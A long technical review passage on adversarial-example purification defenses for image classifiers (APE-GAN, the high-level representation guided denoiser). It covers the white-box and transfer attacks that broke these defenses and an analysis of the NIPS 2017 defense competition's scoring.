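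The two attacks that alter few pixels were much harder to undo on the small datasets. On MNIST, error stayed at 38.6% for JSMA and 27.0% for C&W-L0, while no other attack left more than 2.8%. The training data probably explain this. FGSM at ε = 0.3 changes each pixel by at most 0.3, so any fully white pixel in a training image had a value of at least 0.7 in the original. The generator could learn that white pixels belong to the digit. An attack that limits only the number of pixels it changes can turn black pixels fully white, and a generator that has learned this rule will preserve them.

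On ImageNet, the pattern is less clear. Error after purification was 29.4% for C&W-L0, close to the rates for the other C&W attacks, but 45.0% for JSMA. Resizing also makes all the ImageNet results harder to interpret. The purifier takes 256 × 256-pixel images, while the classifiers take 224 × 224 or 299 × 299, so Shen and colleagues had to resize the images between the two. Resizing blends neighboring pixels, which can by itself damage a finely tuned perturbation. They report no test with resizing alone, so some of the recovery they attribute to the generator may come from resizing.

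APE-GAN also did worse against stronger FGSM attacks. The next table gives error rates at a range of perturbation budgets for APE-GAN, adversarial training, and the two combined.

| Dataset and ε | Classifier alone | APE-GAN | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 35.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.0% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (used in training) | 96.3% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 2.6% |
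| MNIST, 0.4 | 98.0% | 21.0% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 (used in training) | 77.8% | 26.4% | 12.2% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2 | 84.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% | 36.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 86.3% | 55.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4 | 87.2% | 63.4% | 81.7% | 63.2% |

On MNIST, APE-GAN's error jumps from 2.8% to 21.0% when the attack strength increases from 0.3, the value used in training, to 0.4. The digits are still easy to recover at that point. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so after a change of 0.4 the dark ones are still below 0.5 and the bright ones above it. Turning every pixel below 0.5 black and the rest white would restore nearly all of them. The generator evidently learned a narrower correction, fitted to shifts of 0.3.

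The rise in error on CIFAR-10, from 26.4% to 63.4%, is harder to interpret because FGSM with ε = 0.4 moves each color value by 102 out of 255, which may destroy detail that no purifier could restore. On ImageNet, the budgets were much smaller and error rose only slightly, from 38.0% at 4/255 to 42.4% at 16/255, which is twice the training strength. But the undefended classifier's error also rose only slightly over that range, from 72.2% to 74.8%.

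Shen and colleagues proposed combining APE-GAN with adversarial training. On MNIST, the combination had lower error than either defense alone at every ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, it did worse than adversarial training alone, with 23.7% error compared with 12.2%. Against iterative FGSM with two steps of 0.1, adding APE-GAN to adversarial training lowered error from 72.6% to 26.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.0% to 1.9% on MNIST. They did not report results for APE-GAN alone in this test, so the contribution of adversarial training is unknown. None of these attacks took APE-GAN into account.

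### Attacking the generator and the classifier together

Shen and colleagues published their code and trained models and invited others to break the defense. Carlini and Wagner were originally studying MagNet, which they broke by training their own copies of it, and added APE-GAN to their paper because they found the two defenses very similar. They attacked the published implementation of APE-GAN with their existing C&W attack for L2 distance, changing only the logits in its loss from Z(x′) to Z(G(x′)).

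They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, picking the target class for each one at random from the wrong classes. The attack reached its target every time, both with and without the purifier. The table gives the average L2 distance between the original and adversarial images.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | With APE-GAN | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

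The attack counts against APE-GAN because the changes to the images remained small. An L2 distance of 0.72, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, is a shift of about 3.3/255 per value, compared with 2/255 for the classifier alone, and both shifts are hard to see.

The attack's changes were also much smaller than those APE-GAN had learned to remove. On CIFAR-10, FGSM at ε = 0.1 gives an L2 distance of up to 5.5, nearly eight times the distance that broke the defense. On MNIST, FGSM at ε = 0.3 gives up to 8.4, almost four times the 2.17 that broke it. Training at a higher ε would therefore not have addressed the problem.

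In the original evaluation, Shen and colleagues ran C&W-L2 on the classifier alone and then purified the images, which gave an error of 1.5% on MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10. A later version of the attack, which included the generator in its loss, raised the error to 100% on both datasets.

Unlike Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders, APE-GAN did not make the classifier easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, it measurably increased the distortion an attack needed, though the absolute increase was tiny. Carlini and Wagner summarized the gain as roughly 30% for each of the three defenses in their paper, a loose average for APE-GAN, whose increases were 6% and 67%. They reported that the third defense, which trained the classifier on noisy images and limited the output of its units, raised the required distortion by 20% to 30%. They noted that adversarial training achieves a significantly larger increase.

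An attacker without the generator's weights could not have computed these gradients directly. Carlini and Wagner did not test APE-GAN against such an attacker, but their attack on MagNet suggests that keeping the weights secret would have given little protection. They recommended that anyone who relies on such secrecy at least test the defense with adversarial images made on a copy of it, and that everyone else try white-box attacks designed for the defense before claiming robustness.

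### What the generator did to the attacked images

To find out why the attack worked, Carlini and Wagner measured how far the images were from the originals. The adversarial images were 4.3 away on average, and the generator's reconstructions of them were 5.8 away. The generator had moved the images further from the originals, although its pixel loss had trained it to bring them closer. In their sample images, the reconstruction made faint lines introduced by the attack more pronounced.

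On average, the reconstruction was about 35% further from the original than the adversarial image was. Only this ratio between the two figures is informative, because the paper gives neither the dataset nor the scale. Both figures are also larger than any distortion in the table above, so they can't be compared directly with those.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that their adversarial images fool the generator as well as the classifier. That fits with the attacker using the chain rule to compute gradients through both networks, which favors changes that the generator enlarges or makes more harmful. Nothing in APE-GAN's training discouraged this, because its pixel loss covered FGSM images at one strength, and Carlini and Wagner's images were different.

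However, the distances alone don't prove that the generator amplified the perturbation. A generator with no skip connections loses some detail from every image, and this loss also counts toward the 5.8. If the generator had left the perturbation unchanged and added an unrelated reconstruction error of 3.9, the total would also be √(4.3² + 3.9²) ≈ 5.8. The distance between clean images and their reconstructions would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. The stronger lines in the sample images suggest amplification, at least in those cases.

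Later work suggests that purifiers seldom restore the original image even when they help. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how a purifier's output responds to small changes at different places in an image. Purification returned few regions to the clean response. In many more, it smoothed the image so that perturbations were weaker or pointed in a consistent direction. Such a purifier can protect a classifier that is insensitive to what remains. APE-GAN's training did nothing to ensure this insensitivity, because neither of its losses involved the classifier.

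Five years after the attack on APE-GAN, *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) adapted the design to video as 3D APE-GAN and tested it on UCF101, a dataset of short clips of human actions. Paired with an ordinary classifier, it gave higher accuracy on both clean and attacked clips than earlier adversarial training methods. But the paper treats the generator as a preprocessing step and notes that "it is not being attacked", so these results have the same limitation as the 2017 results.

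## The high-level representation guided denoiser (2017)

In December 2017, Liao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed HGD, a purifier whose training loss, unlike APE-GAN's, comes from the classifier. A version of it won the defense competition at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference, but white-box attacks broke HGD in 2018. The group developed the design because an ordinary denoiser had removed most of the noise from strongly attacked photographs, yet the classifier still mislabeled them about as often as before.

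### Less noise, same errors

That first denoiser was pixel-guided, meaning its training loss compared its output with the clean image pixel by pixel. The network was a U-net, a convolutional design with shortcuts from early layers to late ones. Liao and colleagues compared it with a plain autoencoder, using Inception v3 as the target classifier. Half of the attacked test images came from FGSM on Inception v3, and the other half from four steps of iterative FGSM on an ensemble of Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet. Both attacks were oblivious, meaning they were generated without taking the denoiser into account.

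In the table, pixel error is the average absolute difference from the clean image, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel value.

| | No purifier | Plain autoencoder | Pixel-guided U-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error, clean images | 0 | 0.0360 | 0.0150 |
| Pixel error, ε = 4/255 | 0.0177 | 0.0359 | 0.0140 |
| Pixel error, ε = 16/255 | 0.0437 | 0.0360 | 0.0164 |
| Accuracy, clean images | 76.7% | 58.3% | 75.3% |
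| Accuracy, ε = 4/255 | 14.5% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy, ε = 16/255 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 13.8% |

At ε = 16/255, the U-net cut pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net but gave much better accuracy.

The first column helps to explain this. The U-net left an error of 0.0164 in strongly attacked images, almost as large as the error in images attacked at ε = 4/255, and those weaker attacks reduce accuracy to 14.5%. A denoiser can therefore remove most of a strong attack and still leave enough of it to fool the classifier.

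On clean images, the U-net introduced an error nearly as large, 0.0150, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. An error of that size does little harm to accuracy if it points in a direction to which the classifier is not sensitive. The pixel loss doesn't account for this sensitivity, so it counts harmful and harmless errors the same.

### Error amplification

To find out what happened to the leftover noise, Liao and colleagues followed it through the classifier. Let f_l(x) be the output of layer l for a clean image x, and let Δ_l be the change in that output when a perturbed version replaces the image. They measured the relative size of this change:

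E_l = ‖Δ_l‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

A value of 0.1 means the perturbation moved the layer's output by a tenth of the output's size. Dividing by that size makes layers with outputs on different scales comparable.

Liao and colleagues plotted E_l for adversarial images, for images with Gaussian noise, and for adversarial images after cleaning. The curve for the pixel-guided denoiser starts far below the adversarial curve at the pixel level, but climbs from layer to layer. At the top of the network, it is close to the adversarial curve and much higher than the curve for Gaussian noise. The classifier computes its label from these top layers, where the cleaned image is almost as perturbed as the attacked one. Liao and colleagues named this growth the error amplification effect. If every layer enlarged the relative perturbation by 20%, for example, ten layers would enlarge it about sixfold.

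The curves are averages over only 30 images, all from the four-step ensemble attack at ε = 16/255, and they describe one classifier. Later measurements also show that small perturbations can grow inside a network, but they differ on where the growth occurs.

Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, ran a similar test with five classifiers on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. Their denoisers were also trained on pixel error, with similarly disappointing results. For Inception-ResNet v2 under one of the stronger iterative attacks, the denoiser cut the mean squared pixel error from 3.62 to 1.42, but accuracy rose only from 29.6% to 45.7%, far below the 82.0% on clean images. In most cases, the distance between the features of clean and denoised images stayed small through the convolutional layers and then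 jumped at the final fully connected layer, rather than growing steadily.

That jump is hard to interpret because Yoon and colleagues divided the distance by the number of values in the layer but didn't adjust for their size. A layer with larger outputs will show a larger distance even if the relative change is the same. Their other measure, cosine distance, depends only on direction, and it shrank at the last layer in four of the five classifiers.

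Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured the growth of adversarial perturbations without any purifier, in 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. For each pair of neighboring layers, they divided the squared change in the later layer by the squared change in the earlier one, after adjusting for the number of values in each. On average, the largest ratio made up about 70% of the sum. For 87.5% of attacked images, at least one ratio exceeded the range seen under harmless changes such as cropping and flipping, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. This measure isn't relative to the size of the clean features either, so it doesn't directly contradict the smooth climb in E_l, but it does suggest that a few layers often cause most of the amplification.

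### Doubling the correction

Some of the apparent amplification arises simply because the pixel-guided denoiser found the perturbation but subtracted only part of it. Liao and colleagues tested this in their supplement by plotting the noise the denoiser subtracted at each pixel against the noise the attack had added. A perfect denoiser would give a line with slope 1, but the fitted slope was well below 1. The remaining noise was therefore partly a fainter copy of the attack, in the same direction.

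One would expect a pixel loss to produce such small noise estimates. When a network can't determine whether the noise at a pixel is positive or negative, a small estimate usually risks a smaller error than a large one.

Doubling the denoiser's predicted correction brought the slope close to 1. Without any retraining, this raised accuracy from 13.8% to 50.8% at ε = 16/255 and from 20.0% to 40.7% at ε = 4/255, while accuracy on clean images fell from 75.3% to 73.7%. The doubled correction closed about two thirds of the gap to Liao and colleagues' default version of HGD at ε = 16/255 and a little over a third at ε = 4/255. The pixel-guided denoiser was therefore a weaker baseline than it needed to be, though guidance from the classifier still accounts for a substantial part of HGD's advantage.

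### The denoising U-net

HGD kept the U-net and changed the loss. The plain autoencoder had done better than the U-net against attacks on Inception v3, but it was unusable because it reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 76.7% to 58.3%. Its pixel error was about 0.036 whether the input was clean, weakly attacked or strongly attacked, so most of that error must have been detail lost in compression. Kurakin and colleagues, whose competition report includes the team's own account, write that the team replaced the autoencoder because its middle section was too narrow.

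The U-net has two paths. The first processes the image through five blocks of 3 × 3 convolutions, and four of these blocks begin by halving the height and width. The second path has four blocks that enlarge the result. Each of them takes the enlarged output of the block before it and, through a lateral connection, the output of the first-path block that worked at the same resolution. The lateral connections carry fine detail past the low-resolution middle of the network.

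The second change concerns the output. The autoencoder has to redraw the whole image, whereas the U-net D predicts only the noise, which the purifier then subtracts from its input:

G(x′) = x′ − D(x′)

Predicting noise is easier than reconstructing a photograph, and it does little harm on clean images, where the correct prediction is zero at every pixel.

If the U-net fails to recognize a perturbation and predicts no noise, G passes the image to the classifier unchanged. An autoencoder tends to lose fine patterns along with other detail, whether or not it has learned anything about them. This difference probably explains why the autoencoder protected Inception v3 better despite its larger pixel error. The U-net did better against attacks made on another network, Inception v4. At ε = 16/255, accuracy was 41.0% with no purifier, 48.8% with the autoencoder and 55.7% with the pixel-guided U-net.

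### A loss computed inside the classifier

HGD compares the cleaned image and the clean original after both have passed through the classifier. The loss is the L1 distance, or sum of absolute differences, between the outputs of a chosen layer l:

L = ‖f_l(G(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

The classifier's weights stay fixed. The gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier to the denoiser, and training adjusts only the denoiser. Liao and colleagues tried three versions:

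- The feature-guided denoiser uses the output of the last convolutional layer.
- The logits-guided denoiser uses the logits.
- The class-label-guided denoiser drops the comparison with the clean image and minimizes the ordinary classification loss J(G(x′), y), where y is the correct label.

Only the class-label-guided version needs labeled images. The other two use the classifier's response to the clean image as the target, even if the classifier mislabels that image.

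A first-order approximation shows what guidance changes. When the cleaned image is close to the original,

f_l(G(x′)) − f_l(x) ≈ J_l · (G(x′) − x)

where J_l is the Jacobian of the classifier up to layer l. The pixel loss measures the leftover error G(x′) − x directly. The guided loss measures it after multiplication by the classifier's sensitivity, so an error in a sensitive direction is expensive and an error in a direction that the classifier ignores costs nothing. In the three-number example used earlier to explain the 2014 results, where the classifier's score is a + 4b, a leftover error in b would cost four times as much as an equal error in a, and an error in c would be free.

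Guidance does not solve the problem in that example, because the guided loss, like the pixel loss, depends only on the training images. The purifier (a − b, 2c, c) restores every training image exactly, so its guided loss is also zero, but the pipeline is still easier to attack than the classifier alone.

*Amplification trojan network* (2023) turns an architecture borrowed from a defense into an attack by changing the training objective. It places a small network in front of a classifier and trains that network to amplify the effect of adversarial noise, so that the classifier labels clean images normally but fails on images with tiny perturbations.

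### Training data and cost

Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, 30 for each of the 1,000 classes. They made seven attacked versions of each photograph, 210,000 in all, using FGSM and iterative FGSM on Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The attacks were more varied than those used to train APE-GAN, which were FGSM at a single strength for each dataset, but they all belonged to one family.

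Training ran for 20 to 30 passes through the data, in batches of 60 on six GPUs. The Adam optimizer's learning rate started at 0.001 and dropped to 0.0001 when the loss stopped improving. The final model was the one with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

Liao and colleagues mainly compared HGD with ensemble adversarial training, a version of adversarial training that includes attacked images made with other networks. The adversarially trained Inception v3 in their experiments had needed about 200 passes through all 1.2 million ImageNet training images, or around 240 million image presentations, compared with at most 6.3 million for HGD. They concluded that learning to denoise is much easier than learning to classify and resist attacks at once. HGD does require much less training for someone who already has a classifier, but its count leaves out the training of that classifier.

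### Results against adversarial training

The next table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 with each defense. The first two attack columns use the same attacks as before. The other two use FGSM and four-step iterative FGSM on Inception v4, which was not used to make the training images. Each pair of columns covers 40,000 attacked images.

| Defense | Clean | Attacks on Inception v3, 4/255 | Attacks on Inception v3, 16/255 | Attacks on Inception v4, 4/255 | Attacks on Inception v4, 16/255 |
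|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logits-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Class-label-guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

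All three guided denoisers beat adversarial training in every attack column. Liao and colleagues considered the differences between them minor and made the logits-guided version their default because it was highly accurate under attack and lost only half a point of accuracy on clean images. Its E_l at the classifier's top layer was close to that of random noise, so the guided loss had largely suppressed error amplification for these attacks.

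Oddly, the class-label-guided denoiser was more accurate on images attacked at ε = 4/255 (75.8%) than on clean images (74.9%). A possible cause is label leaking, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had described in adversarially trained classifiers. If an attacker computes FGSM from the correct label, the pattern of the noise carries information about that label. A network trained on many such images can learn to use this information, which would inflate its accuracy under attack.

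The lead over adversarial training also varied by attack. At ε = 16/255, the logits-guided denoiser led by about 16 points on FGSM images made with Inception v3 and 17 points on those made with Inception v4. On the four-step attacks, it led by 6.4 points for the ensemble that included Inception v3 and 3.8 points for Inception v4.

In a harder test, Liao and colleagues attacked five other networks at once. The logits-guided denoiser again did far better than adversarial training against FGSM at ε = 16/255, with 70.5% accuracy compared with 50.2%. Against eight steps of iterative FGSM at the same budget, the two defenses were nearly equal, at 59.4% and 59.3%. The supplement describes these results as a win by a large margin, which is true only of the one-step attack.

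Combining the denoiser with adversarial training did little to improve accuracy. At ε = 16/255, a logits-guided denoiser trained for the adversarially trained Inception v3 reached 72.5% on attacks aimed at that classifier, while the denoiser paired with the ordinary Inception v3 reached 69.2% on its own set of attacks. On attacks made with Inception v4, the combined defense reached 72.1% and the ordinary pairing 72.2%.

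That experiment also gives a reason to distrust the baseline figures. Without a denoiser, the adversarially trained classifier scored 61.7% on attacks computed with its own gradients and 58.0% on attacks computed for the ordinary Inception v3. Attacks computed for a different model should not work better than attacks computed for the classifier itself. Kurakin and colleagues warn that adversarial training often masks gradients, making them less useful to an attacker without moving the boundaries between classes very much, and that may have happened here. If so, neither defense had been tested against a strong attack designed for it.

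### Transfer to another classifier and to new classes

Because the guided loss uses a particular classifier, HGD might have been useful only for that classifier. To check, Liao and colleagues placed the logits-guided denoiser they had trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. The table compares it with one they trained with the ResNet.

| ResNet with | Clean | First attack set, 4/255 | First attack set, 16/255 | Attacks on Inception v4, 4/255 | Attacks on Inception v4, 16/255 |
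|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 78.5% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| Denoiser trained with Inception v3 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| Denoiser trained with the ResNet | 78.4% | 76.1% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 74.6% |

The borrowed denoiser was never more than two percentage points behind in accuracy. Half of the first attack set used FGSM on Inception v3 alone, so it was a relatively weak transfer attack against the ResNet. But the result also holds for the ensemble attack, which used a ResNet's gradients. At ε = 16/255, that attack cut the undefended ResNet's accuracy to 25.3%, and the two denoisers brought it back to 67.1% and 68.1%.

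Another experiment in the supplement suggests a limit to this kind of transfer. Liao and colleagues trained one logits-guided denoiser with the ordinary Inception v3 and another with the adversarially trained version. When each denoiser fed its own classifier and they averaged the two sets of logits, accuracy at ε = 4/255 on the first attack set was 77.4%. When each denoiser fed both classifiers, it dropped to 69.9%. The denoiser trained with the ordinary Inception v3 reached 75.6% when it alone fed both classifiers, so the drop probably came from feeding the other denoiser's output to the ordinary classifier. An adversarially trained classifier tolerates some perturbations that would mislead an ordinary one, so a loss computed inside it penalizes the denoiser less for leaving them in. Liao and colleagues did not test that combination alone.

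The test on new classes used a logits-guided denoiser trained on images from 750 of the 1,000 classes, with 40 images per class to keep the total at 30,000, and tested on the other 250. Accuracy on attacks against Inception v3 was 73.9% at ε = 4/255 and 65.7% at ε = 16/255, compared with 15.4% and 15.3% without the denoiser. The denoiser trained on all classes had reached 75.2% and 69.2% on its own test images. Evidently the denoiser had learned something about the noise that doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. The classifier had been trained on all 1,000 classes, so the 250 test classes were new only to the denoiser.

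### The same attacks from a different network

Liao and colleagues called the attacks on Inception v4 their black-box test because that network had not been used to make the training images. The attacks still used FGSM and iterative FGSM, the same two methods as in training, and their budgets of 4/255 and 16/255 were within the training range. High accuracy on this test shows that the denoiser could handle noise that these methods generated from a new network. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that the denoiser's ability depends on how representative its training attacks are, and suggested adding other kinds of attack to the training set.

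Dong, Pang and two colleagues (2019), three of whom had also worked on HGD, used a different kind of attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They made adversarial images at ε = 16/255 to fool four ordinary networks at once, without using any defense, and then tested the images on the competition version of HGD and seven other defenses.

Their attacks combined three modifications of FGSM. Momentum carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, which steadies the direction of an iterative attack. The diverse inputs method randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. The translation-invariant method blurs the gradient before taking its sign, which approximates an attack on many slightly shifted copies of the image and gives a smoother perturbation. The table shows how often each attack caused a misclassification.

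| Attack | HGD | Range for the seven other defenses |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 13.4% to 38.1% |
| FGSM, translation-invariant | 29.9% | 31.2% to 43.3% |
| Iterative with momentum | 38.6% | 32.8% to 67.7% |
| Iterative with momentum, translation-invariant | 73.3% | 68.3% to 77.2% |
| Iterative with momentum and diverse inputs | 57.7% | 45.9% to 82.5% |
| Iterative with momentum and diverse inputs, translation-invariant | 82.6% | 78.0% to 84.8% |

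HGD was by far the best of the eight defenses against plain FGSM but unremarkable against the strongest attack. The second row is the most informative about a trained denoiser, because the attacker still takes a single step within the same budget and changes only the texture of the noise. When Dong and colleagues made the images with Inception v3 alone, blurring the gradient raised HGD's failure rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, about ninefold, and that of one adversarially trained classifier from 15.6% to 28.2%, less than double. Blurring strengthened the attack against every defense, but most against HGD, which had learned what ordinary FGSM noise looks like.

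Attacks have improved considerably since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used more than a hundred methods to generate adversarial images on a ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. FGSM fooled HGD 8.8% of the time and an unprotected Inception v3 32.8% of the time. The strongest of the image-transforming attacks they compared, which averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations, fooled HGD 98.1% of the time and Inception v3 98.7%. FGSM fooled an adversarially trained model more often than it fooled HGD, 40.0% of the time, but the strongest attack fooled that model only 60.9% of the time. None of these attacks used HGD's weights or knowledge that HGD was present.

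### Cleaned images further from the originals

The plots of E_l show that, at the pixel level, HGD's cleaned images were further from the originals than the attacked images were. Their error fell below that of the attacked images only deeper in the classifier. In the paper's magnified examples, the noise HGD added is visible as extra texture, where the pixel-guided denoiser left a smoother image.

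Liao and colleagues explained this with the same kind of plot that had shown the pixel-guided denoiser removing too little noise. The noise that the logits-guided version subtracted was strongly correlated with the noise the attack had added, so it did remove the perturbation. But the slope was above 1, meaning that it subtracted too much on average, and the points were widely scattered around the line. They concluded that HGD both reduces the adversarial noise and adds a perturbation of its own that pushes the classifier toward the right answer, and they called it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

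The guided loss does not penalize denoising errors that have no effect on the classifier. An error that cancels the effect of leftover adversarial noise lowers the loss, even if it makes the image less like the original. The pixel loss penalizes both kinds of error.

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) builds a defense from the second mechanism alone. Its added layer gives each input a small perturbation that raises the classifier's confidence in the label it already favors. The layer needs no training and no attacked images. Unlike HGD, it can't correct an image that the classifier already mislabels, because it would reinforce the wrong label. HGD's training on pairs of clean and attacked images taught it which way to change an input, so its help depends on recognizing the attack.

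Like HGD, APE-GAN moved attacked images further from the originals, but it failed completely as a defense. HGD kept its accuracy high, though only against much weaker, oblivious attacks.

HGD is only partly a denoiser. It subtracts an estimate of the adversarial noise, but it is trained to make a classifier's internal representations of the denoised and clean images agree, rather than to reproduce the clean image. It works more like a set of extra layers, trained separately and placed in front of the classifier, that output an image. The pixel-guided denoiser, which failed to protect Inception v3, is better at recovering the original photograph.

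## What winning the NIPS 2017 defense competition showed

Liao and colleagues chose the attacks for their own tests of HGD. The NIPS 2017 competition, which Google Brain organized, tested a version of HGD on attacks from many other teams. That version won with an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its accuracy against the most effective attack was only 11.8%.

### The rules

The competition had three tracks. In the untargeted attack track, teams wrote programs that altered images to cause any wrong label. In the targeted attack track, the programs aimed for a specified wrong label. In the defense track, teams wrote programs that labeled images. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

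For the final round, Kurakin and colleagues collected 5,000 new photographs that fit ImageNet's categories. They kept the photographs secret, and none had appeared in a public dataset, so no team could have trained on them. They split the photographs into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch a perturbation budget of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255. Each attack program received the images and the budget. The organizers cut back any change that exceeded the budget, then ran every defense on every attacked image.

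Three practice rounds gave teams an idea of how well their programs worked, but an attack program could not send an image to a defense and adjust it in response to the output. Every attack therefore depended on transfer from models that the attacking team already had.

The score of a defense d was

score(d) = (1 / (|A|·N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(xₖ)) = yₖ ]

Here xₖ is the k-th photograph, yₖ is its correct label, a(xₖ) is the version that attack a produced, and N = 5,000. The bracket equals 1 if the defense gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. A is the set of attacks that processed every image without crashing or running out of time. The score is the defense's accuracy averaged over these attacks, all weighted equally, and does not include accuracy on clean images.

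### Four denoisers for four classifiers

The winning team, TSAIL, consisted of the six researchers who designed HGD. Liao and colleagues describe an entry with four feature-guided denoisers, each trained for a different classifier. Two of the classifiers, an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2, had already gone through ensemble adversarial training. The other two were a ResNet-152 and a ResNeXt-101.

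The team made the training images by attacking 20,000 ImageNet photographs, 20 per class, in 14 ways. All the attacks used ε = 16/255, and most were iterative attacks on ensembles of many models. That made the training set harder than the one in their main experiments, which included much weaker attacks. In the finished entry, each of the four denoisers cleaned the image for its own classifier. The program then averaged the classifiers' logits and chose the class with the highest average.

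The entry therefore combined guided denoising, adversarial training and averaging over several networks, and its score does not show how much each contributed.

The table lists the five best defenses, the entry ranked 24th and the organizers' best baseline. The worst-case column gives each defense's accuracy against the attack that was most effective against it. The organizers calculated this column after the competition and did not use it for the ranking.

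| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Median time per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 s |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 s |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 s |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 s |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 s |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 s |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 s |

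TSAIL won on average accuracy, making about 39% fewer errors than the runner-up, and its program was the fastest of the top five. But the top four entries rank in reverse order on worst-case accuracy, and the 24th-place entry had the highest worst-case accuracy of any defense.

### How an average hides a failure

The organizers also published raw scores, which count correctly labeled images. TSAIL's was 691,044. Dividing this by its exact score of 0.953164 gives 725,000 attacked images, which is 145 attacks each applied to 5,000 photographs. Teams had submitted 156 attacks, so 11 must have been invalid.

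TSAIL's defense labeled 691,044 of 725,000 images correctly and mislabeled the other 33,956. Against the most effective of the 145 attacks, it labeled 592 of 5,000 images correctly (11.84%), and the 4,408 it mislabeled made up 13% of all its errors. The other 144 attacks caused about 205 errors each, an error rate of 4.1%.

This failure barely affected the score, because a single attack can change the average by at most 1/145, or 0.7 percentage points. If the defense had labeled every image from its worst attack correctly, it would have scored 95.9% instead of 95.3%. TSAIL led the runner-up by 21,489 images, so it could have mislabeled every image from four more attacks and still have won.

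The 11.8% accuracy also covers all four perturbation budgets combined. If each budget came up equally often, accuracy against this attack at 4/255 was at most 47%, even if every correctly labeled image was in the 4/255 batches. The attack evidently did not depend on the largest perturbations.

Weak attacks raised the average. Between 54 and 65 of the 145 valid attacks were targeted, and Kurakin and colleagues describe targeted attacks as much weaker than untargeted ones. Even the best targeted attack produced its chosen label only 40% of the time, averaged over the defenses. Any wrong label counted as an error, but a perturbation aimed at one class tends to transfer poorly to other models.

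Average accuracy is the right measure for a defender who expects attacks drawn at random from these 145 programs. Worst-case accuracy matters more if the attacker can find out which program works best and use it every time. By that measure, the entry ranked 24th was far better than TSAIL's, although it mislabeled 2.7 times as many images overall. An attacker who can try all the programs on each photograph does even better. TSAIL's defense labeled 592 of the 5,000 photographs correctly against the most effective program, so it can have labeled at most 592 correctly against every one of the 145.

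### An unfamiliar kind of attack

Kurakin and colleagues do not name the attack behind the 11.8%. Two later pieces of evidence suggest it may have come from the company Preferred Networks, whose team finished fourth in the untargeted track.

Most teams computed gradients for each image they attacked, as FGSM and its descendants do. The Preferred Networks team instead trained a network to produce adversarial images directly. During training, the network altered an image and eight existing classifiers labeled the result. The team then used the classifiers' gradients to adjust the network's weights so that the classifiers would make more errors. The network also received one classifier's gradients as an extra input. Once trained, it smoothed away fine texture, such as a panda's fur, and added patches that resembled jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers then labeled the image as a jigsaw puzzle, although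 the team had not trained the network to target that class.

TSAIL had trained its denoisers on FGSM and iterative FGSM, whose noise looks quite different. Preferred Networks reports that another participant reanalyzed the results with a method like PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and that Preferred Networks' attack came first. The company takes this as a sign that its attack was especially effective against the top defenses.

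In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested TSAIL's defense on the five best attacks of 2017. They counted an image as correct only if the defense labeled all five attacked versions correctly. Accuracy was 0.04%, or about 20 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Without the attacks by Preferred Networks and the team toshi_k, which had finished fifth, accuracy was 13.4%.

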